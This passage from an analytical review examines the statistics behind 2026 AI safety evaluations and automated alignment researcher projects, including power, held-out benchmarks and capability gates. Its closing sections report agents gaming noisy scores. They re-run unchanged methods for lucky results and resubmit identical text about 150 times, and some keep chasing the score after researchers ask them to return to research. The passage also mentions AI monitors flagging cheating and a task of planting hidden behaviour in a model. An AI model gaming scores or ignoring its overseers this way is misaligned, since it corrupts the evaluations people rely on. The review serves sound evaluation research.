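Other audits use published scores to check whether the tests could support a comparison between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard and found that 11 lacked the sample size for 80% power. On a second benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten were also unresolved. Both benchmarks test capabilities and are many times larger than the safety suites in Kaur's audit.

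*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, with models as the units of analysis. Its main comparison across benchmarks covers 18 models. Model scores on most of the tests are fairly precise, with median standard errors between 1.6 and 4.0 points. But with so few models, the study has only about 35% power to detect a correlation of 0.4 between two benchmarks, and it reaches 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.62. Testing each model on more prompts would hardly change this.

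### What reporting guidelines ask for

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) proposes a standard record for evaluation results, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. Its five parts cover an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later use and publication. The preparation part has items on splits and holdouts, where an evaluator would describe which data stayed out of development. Every score also has a path from benchmark family down to subset and scoring rule, so a reader can see whether an average depends on one subset.

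Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely compare two independent measurements.

None of the item groups in Evaluation Cards is specifically about sample size or power. The framework leaves commitments made before a run to other records, such as preregistrations, so a planned number of held-out units would belong there. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends that medical studies comparing systems should ideally calculate in advance how many cases they need to detect a clinically important difference. It also notes that researchers are still working out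 what difference matters for many metrics.

Conference checklists are more specific about error bars. The checklist attached to *JailBound* (2026), a paper on jailbreak evaluation, has authors state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. A paper can satisfy this with an interval over prompts from a single attack family if it describes the interval correctly. A careful reader can then notice that variation between families is missing, but the checklist doesn't require authors to measure it.

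Under Kaur's proposed template, a developer would report, for each category of harm, the unit of a trial, the numbers of trials and harmful outcomes, the intraclass correlation and a minimum detectable effect fixed in advance. The developer would also report attack success on held-out attack families. Most of this takes little extra work, but the held-out families require new tests.

*Membrane* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, gives an interval for every result and reports variation between its three seeds separately. It notes that a guard that blocks all 320 harmful prompts in a test could still have a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

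### Cyber ranges and time horizons

Measurements by well-known evaluation organisations can also depend on very few tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

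The rate doubled, but ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish an improvement. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.37. The 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. Those attempts would still be on one range, and the newer checkpoint might have improved only on that network.

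There is stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint can complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that it was the first model to complete one such range, "Cooling Tower", and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A single success is enough to show that a model can complete this range, but estimating how often it does so takes many more attempts, and drawing conclusions about industrial systems in general takes more ranges.

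AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubles every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend, which would be hard to tell from only two models.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each AI agent's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR runs the agent on many tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at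 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take a human 16 hours or longer. Eight attempts at each of those five would give 40 results. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.48, as in the ClawsBench pilot, those results would provide about as much information as nine independent attempts. The many short tasks help to fit the curve, but they provide little evidence about the task length at which an agent that completes nearly all of them will start to fail. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

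In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 and found that this made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. Such tasks are slow to write, and models have since improved enough that there are again too few of the longest ones.

### What an audit can't show

A conclusion may be correct even if the test behind it was too small to support it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that, for this reason, Bean and colleagues' 16% figure doesn't imply that the differences reported in the other benchmarks are noise.

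Auditors sometimes can't tell whether the evidence for a claim was sufficient. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 published claims about models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. It could not assess five of them, because four lacked a necessary number, such as the sample size or the baseline score, and the fifth used a measure that the audit's method didn't cover. According to the paper, such a claim may well be true, but nobody can check it.

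Audits can also contain errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes mistakes in a study that checked five safety benchmarks, including one that the researchers introduced while fixing an earlier one. None was visible in the reported numbers. This too is a single case, with two models, 200 items and one seed.

To estimate how many published claims are wrong, an auditor would also need to know how many of the tested methods work. Suppose 100 teams each test a new method with 520 prompts, using Kaur's assumptions, and 50 of the methods halve the harm rate while the others do nothing. With 22.6% power, about 11 of the working methods and two or three of the useless ones would give significant results, so more than four in five significant claims would be correct. If only 10 of the 100 methods worked, the tests would have the same power, but about two working methods and four or five useless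 ones would reach significance, so two in three significant claims would be wrong.

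## Case reports: AI agents' safety methods judged on a few held-out units

In 2026, several teams had AI agents try to improve a safety score. An agent proposes a training method, runs it, checks the score and tries again, which is called hill-climbing. Researchers call an agent that does this with little human direction an automated alignment researcher (AAR). Agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, but these teams tested each finished method on very few new benchmarks or models.

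### March: three safety failures and one main model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of unsafe behaviour and fine-tunes the model to remove it. The agent writes "hypotheses", categories of queries it expects to trigger the behaviour, and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each. It keeps about 10% of the hypotheses out of training. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses give 50 to 60 in all, so the held-out set for each behaviour contains only five or six hypotheses, or 100 to 120 harmful queries.

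Two of the three failures also had an outside benchmark. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, and a political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The published margins of error are about 2.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain either improvement. But each improvement is a single result on one benchmark with one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

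Zhang and colleagues tried a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on sycophancy only. They report that its failure rate fell by more than 2 points, which on 100 to 120 queries is two or three answers. They explain that Llama lost other abilities easily, so the agent used 85% of the training budget on ordinary data to protect them. The explanation is plausible, but one large gain and one small one give little basis for predicting how the method would affect a third model.

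### April: one model pair and two new datasets

Wen and colleagues had nine agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, using the single model pair described earlier. They measured results by PGR, the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model that the student closes. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after about 800 agent-hours and roughly $18,000 in costs.

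The difference of 0.74 is the gain on a single unit, which leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating a confidence interval for model pairs in general. Across six combinations of model pair and task, the gains in Shi and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 41 PGR points (0.41). If that were the true spread here, the 95% interval for the average gain would be 0.74 ± 0.80, or −0.06 to 1.54. That standard deviation comes from a different method and is itself uncertain. The true average gain is also probably lower than 0.74, because 0.97 is the best of a great many scored submissions.

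The test data included an out-of-distribution split, meaning examples from sources not used in training, but this was a weak check. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and it ignored the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues found that ideas of this kind also scored well on their out-of-distribution mathematics and coding data, because the same shortcut worked there. Problems from a new source don't count as a new held-out unit if they share the feature that a method exploits.

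For this reason they let the agents hill-climb only on the chat data, and kept mathematics and coding for testing whether ideas carry over. They tested two ideas on the mathematics and coding datasets, allowing settings to be retuned but not the method to be changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports the scores.

| Idea | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
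|---|---|---|
| The agents' best idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The other idea | 0.75 | below 0 |

For the best idea, the two PGR scores have a mean of 0.705 and a standard deviation of 0.332. The standard error is 0.332 / √2 = 0.235, and the 95% t multiplier for two units is 12.71, so the interval is 0.705 ± 2.99, or about −2.3 to 3.7, which includes every plausible PGR.

The separate scores are more useful. The best idea nearly closed the gap on mathematics and closed about half of it on coding, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The other idea made the student worse than its teacher on coding. This one clear failure refutes the claim that the agents' ideas always carry over. The four scores aren't four independent units, because both ideas were tested on the same two datasets and both did worse on coding than on mathematics.

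Wen and colleagues also explain the failure. The idea depends on the strong model's predictions before any training, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. If this explanation is right, checking the untrained model's accuracy on a new task before using the idea would be a better guide than an average over two datasets.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. They also don't state how large a gain the test could have detected, so it doesn't distinguish a useless method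 from a modestly useful one.

They suspect they drew out the model's predictions poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also think agents tend to find tricks specific to the models and data they work on, and recommend using several domains during the search. Anthropic's summary makes the same recommendation and adds that generalization "isn't a given".

### August: ten failures with one held-out benchmark each

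*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten safety failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and they tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The best methods' overall scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking, which here means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

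Chen and colleagues made several choices that affect what the results can support:

- **Models.** They used five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A model was eligible for a failure only if its score on every benchmark lay between 0.05 and 0.9, and they picked the eligible model with the most room to improve. The results therefore apply to models that clearly have the failure. If a model's first score was low partly by chance, its measured gain is also slightly too large.
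- **Held-out benchmarks.** Each had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search, but with different material. For eight failures this was a different dataset or task. For power seeking it was an unseen set of games from the same benchmark, and for privacy it was the part of a benchmark concerning European data protection law.
- **Reported methods.** For the held-out benchmarks, they report the method that led the agents' own leaderboard. For two further tests, they took the leading methods and chose the one with the highest held-out score.

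Because of the last choice, the held-out benchmark had two roles. It was a fair test of the leaderboard's top method, since nobody had used it to choose that method. For the two further tests it became a validation set, as Chen and colleagues point out. One of these was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. The other applied the chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, again on the held-out benchmark. The model was new, but the benchmark had already influenced which method they chose.

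### What ten wins out of ten support

The leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. A sign test on ten wins out of ten gives p = 0.002. But the ten failures involve only five models. Qwen3.5-2B was used for three, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Olmo-3-7B for two each, and Gemma-2-2B for one. Counting each model once gives five wins out of five and p = 0.0625, which is not significant.

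The agents also produced a different method for each failure, so the ten wins are evidence about what a team of agents with these tools tends to find. For someone who wants to use the deception method, the relevant sample is one held-out benchmark.

| Claim | Units | Wins | Sign-test p-value | 95% upper bound on the share of units without a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents find methods that carry over, for failures in general | 10 failures | 10 | 0.002 | 26% |
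| The same, for models in general | 5 models | 5 | 0.063 | 45% |
| One particular method carries over to other benchmarks | 1 benchmark | 1 | 1.00 | 95% |

Counting by failure and counting by model are both defensible. Three failures on Qwen3.5-2B involve different methods and benchmarks, so their results may be nearly independent. But a model that is easy to retrain will be easy to retrain for all three. Reporting both counts would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice between them.

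A win also requires only a higher score than the untrained model's, by any margin. Chen and colleagues compared their methods with human researchers' ideas on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for, so those comparisons are not held-out tests.

In the Petri audits, which played no part in choosing the methods, the agents' methods gave safer results than the untrained model for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so any bias it has towards one style of answer would affect all ten results, and testing more types of failure wouldn't average it out.

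The next table counts the new material that each project used to test one finished method.

| Project | Models used in the search | New tests of one method |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 main model | 5 or 6 held-out hypotheses, an outside benchmark for two of three failures, a second model for one |
| Wen and colleagues | 1 model pair | 2 datasets; a production model for one method |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 model per failure | 1 held-out benchmark, 1 larger model, 1 audit |

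No method in these main tests faced six new benchmarks or models, the fewest that can give a significant sign test.

### A capability gate that lets 10-point losses through

Safety training can damage a model's other abilities, so Chen and colleagues also tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 tests of following precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if, on any of these, the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

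With 200 prompts and 70% accuracy, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so the two overlap unless the measured drop exceeds about 12.7 points. Testing the drop directly would be much stricter, rejecting a method for a measured drop of about 9 points even if the two scores were independent. A method that truly lowered IFEval accuracy by 10 points would pass the gate about three times in four.

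In the appendix's results for the ten reported methods, MMLU accuracy held level or rose for eight and GSM8K accuracy for seven, although the reward hacking method lost 10 points on GSM8K. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for the prompt injection, deception, jailbreak, privacy and hallucination methods. All of these drops passed the gate, which Chen and colleagues calculate catches only drops above roughly 11 to 13 points.

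None of the ten drops on IFEval was large enough on its own to trigger the gate, but together they are strong evidence of a loss. Under the null hypothesis that the methods don't affect instruction-following, ten drops out of ten has a p-value of 0.002, the same as the ten wins on the held-out benchmarks. Counting by model gives five drops out of five, which also matches the wins. Anyone who accepts the wins as evidence that the methods carry over should also accept the drops as evidence that they make models worse at following instructions.

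The published figures also imply a minimum average loss of 5.25 points. The average would be this low if four of the five largest drops were 9.5 points, one was 12, and the other five failures lost only half a point each, which is one prompt in 200. Even then, the t interval across the ten failures would be 1.6 to 8.9 points. The true average loss is probably larger than 5.25 points, because the other five drops are unlikely to have been so small and the gate favoured methods whose capability scores came out high by luck.

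All ten runs used the same 200 instruction prompts, and the three failures on Qwen3.5-2B share one baseline score. The average loss might therefore be somewhat different with another sample of prompts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The abstract of their first version nonetheless claimed to preserve general capability. A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changed this to "largely preserving" and dropped "reliably" from the title. Anthropic summarised the study as finding fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

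A non-inferiority test would have required evidence that a method's loss is smaller than a stated margin, rather than evidence that a loss exists. With a margin of 5 points and no true loss, such a test needs about 1,040 prompts per model for 80% power if the two sets of answers are independent. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this number. Pooling the drops across all ten failures, as above, is an easier improvement because it needs no new data.

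A similar gate mattered in two larger runs. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety dimensions at once, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, so the gate rejected any method whose over-refusal rating was clearly above the untrained model's. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the winning method for the smaller model scored 1.047, compared with 1.011 before training. It passed with the lower end of its interval exactly at the limit of 1.024. The winning method for the larger model passed by 0.001.

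This is expected when agents search for the highest score that passes. Methods that refuse a little more score higher, so the best passing method tends to be close to the threshold, where noise determines which methods pass. In the run on the larger model, all twelve rejected methods that outscored the winner had failed the over-refusal check. Chen and colleagues note that the winner's own verdict "carries real measurement noise".

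### How long the agents took to beat the human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. They recorded how many hours the agents needed to find a method that beat the best human idea.

| Failure | Human ideas | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 |
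| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 |

The average is 6.4 hours, with a published interval of 1.9 to 10.9. The interval correctly treats the failures as the units. The seven times have a standard deviation of 4.8 hours, so the standard error is 1.8. With the t value for seven units, 2.45, the interval is 1.9 to 10.8, matching the published one apart from rounding. Using 1.96 instead would have given 2.8 to 9.9, about a fifth narrower.

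However, the average mixes two situations. For social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero. On reward hacking, for example, the agents beat the humans with their first valid method. For the other four failures, the study reports an average of 8.6 hours, and the t interval is 0.9 to 16.3 hours. Four units are enough to show that the agents overtook the humans in less than a day on average, but not whether that average is closer to one hour or sixteen.

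The prediction interval is more relevant to someone planning to use agents on an eighth failure. It runs from −6.3 to 19 hours. Times can't be negative, so a bell curve fits them poorly, but the upper end still suggests that the next failure could take three times the average.

The comparison favours the agents in other ways too. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking this maximum biases the agents' score upwards, and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it shows that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. In the abstract of the revised version, they describe the human ideas as "one-shot".

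### Winners that worked on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether one benchmark is enough to guide the search. A team of agents worked on prompt injection and saw its score on only one benchmark. The researchers then tested the winning method on three others.

| Benchmark | Role | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Guided the search | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | New | −11.9% |
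| Tensor Trust, hijacking | New | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | New | 69.4% |

They conclude that hill-climbing on one benchmark doesn't reliably produce a method that generalizes. Two of the three new results support this. But the main study's only held-out test for prompt injection was InjecAgent, and by that test alone the method would have been a clear success. A team that holds out a single benchmark could therefore judge the same method excellent or useless, depending on which benchmark it chose.

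The three new results average 19.8% with a standard deviation of 43 points, and the t interval runs from −88% to 128%. The two Tensor Trust sets also come from the same online game, so they may be closer to one unit than two. As with the two datasets in April, the interval adds no useful information to the individual scores.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks supports the conclusion better. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods on Phi-4-mini, with each team optimising against a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT when its team was optimising against that benchmark. Each team's best method was then tested on three held-out benchmarks. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with scores rising on one held-out benchmark and falling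 on the other two.

The experiment produced three winners with the same disappointing result, which is more convincing than one winner tested on three benchmarks. However, it covers only one model and one kind of failure. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to methods that generalize, and they advise using as many as possible during the search. But each benchmark added to the search leaves one fewer for the final test, unless the team can find or build more.

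### Four audited methods per failure

Chen and colleagues ran their main audits only on the methods they selected. For deception and prompt injection, they also tested whether a higher leaderboard score means safer behaviour in an audit. They ranked the methods and audited four for each failure, one each from near the bottom, the 10th percentile, the middle and the top. They audited each method 100 times, and judges scored each audit from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer.

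| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement comes between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winning method scored 5.65 ± 0.61 and the middle one 5.42 ± 0.64. The difference of 0.23 points has an interval of about ±0.9, so the winner could be better or worse than the middle method.

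A hundred audits per method are enough to estimate each of the eight points fairly well, but not the shape of the curve between them. Each failure contributes only four methods, and those methods differ in many ways besides their score. Chen and colleagues present the result as a question and give three explanations that fit equally well. The benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain score, the small models may be near the safest behaviour they can reach, or the returns may be steady but slow. Telling these explanations apart would take more failures and more methods at the top of the leaderboard, rather than more audits.

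The method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a slightly positive score on the benchmarks, but in the audit the model did significantly worse with it than with no training.

### Single runs and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of their set-up matter by removing parts and rerunning the sycophancy search. Each row below gives the best score from one run of five agents after 150 methods.

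| Internet | Literature review | Shared forum | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| No | Yes, prepared in advance | Yes | 29.4% |

In the main text, Chen and colleagues estimate that the forum adds about six points (23.3% versus 17.1%) and the literature review nearly nine (29.4% versus 20.7%). The first estimate starts from the complete set-up, but the second starts from a run without the internet. The run with neither internet nor literature review scored only 2.6 points below the complete set-up.

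The run without internet access beat the complete set-up by 6.1 points, a gap as large as the forum's apparent benefit. Both differences are probably mostly chance. Chen and colleagues report that when they repeated a condition, the runs differed by more than the gaps in this table, and they call the ordering "suggestive rather than established".

If the standard deviation between runs were 6 points, detecting a true difference of 6 points with 80% power would take about 17 runs of each kind. That would be a substantial experiment, at up to 48 hours per run, but only repeated runs can answer the question. The 150 methods within a run can't replace them, because the agents share a forum and copy one another's ideas.

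In April, Wen and colleagues reported that nine agents that each started from a different research direction progressed much faster than nine that started from none, but each condition was a single team of communicating agents. In August, Chen and colleagues ran a related comparison on jailbreaks, with seven teams of each type. Teams given no human ideas, one shared idea or five different ideas performed about equally well, and those given no ideas finished highest.

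The two experiments differ in the task, the agents and the kind of guidance, so the August result doesn't refute the April one. It also doesn't establish that guidance is useless. Seven runs of each type give 80% power only for differences of about 1.6 between-run standard deviations or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The study's wider comparison, with 30 guided and 30 unguided runs over seven failures, is better evidence that guidance from a single human idea adds little. Chen and colleagues conclude only that current agents may not need it.

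In another single run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tried over 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The Petri audit that produced the 65% also guided the search, so the figure is a development score for one model, with no held-out test. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't apply directly to alignment overall.

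### Agents that exploit noise

An agent can improve a noisy score without improving its method. In April, some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation of models. Wen and colleagues considered limiting submissions, but found that this suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

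In August, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to read the record of every attempt and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Of these, 26 were re-runs of an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

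Re-running the same method can raise its highest score through noise alone. The test questions stay the same, so the noise comes from retraining, the model's sampled answers and the judge. If these together gave the score a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten submissions would be about 4.6 points above the method's average score. That is most of the six-point difference that removing the forum appeared to make. Averaging all of a method's scores, instead of keeping the highest, removes this gain.

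Researchers at Arcadia Impact saw the same behaviour in runs where four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and a held-out score determined their leaderboard rank. In one run, an agent concluded that noise dominated the held-out score and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. In another, the agents had to write an argued blog post, which an AI judge scored. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The researchers asked them to return to proper research, but they kept pursuing the score. The same thing happened in a second run with a different Claude model.

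In the most successful run, the agents had to build into a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The score was unusable because they reached the maximum almost immediately, so they designed harder tests and improved their methods against those. When the researchers repeated the run, the agents behaved in roughly the same way. Three tasks, two of them run twice, are too few to estimate how often agents exploit noise, but they show that the behaviour can recur when a run is repeated.

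In Arcadia Impact's runs, the held-out score was part of the competition, so the agents could exploit its noise even without seeing the data. Chen and colleagues avoided this by never showing agents their scores on the held-out benchmark. A lucky re-run could still put a method at the top of the leaderboard, but would not raise its held-out result.

The 2.4% rate describes methods, and methods from one run share a forum and a leaderboard, so predicting how likely the next run is to contain such behaviour requires knowing how many of the runs had any. The rate also depends on AI monitors recognising the behaviour in the records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which introduces the HackBench benchmark, found that current research agents can't locate such hacks well enough. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the true rate was probably at least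 2.4%, and a more evasive agent could make the measured rate less informative.
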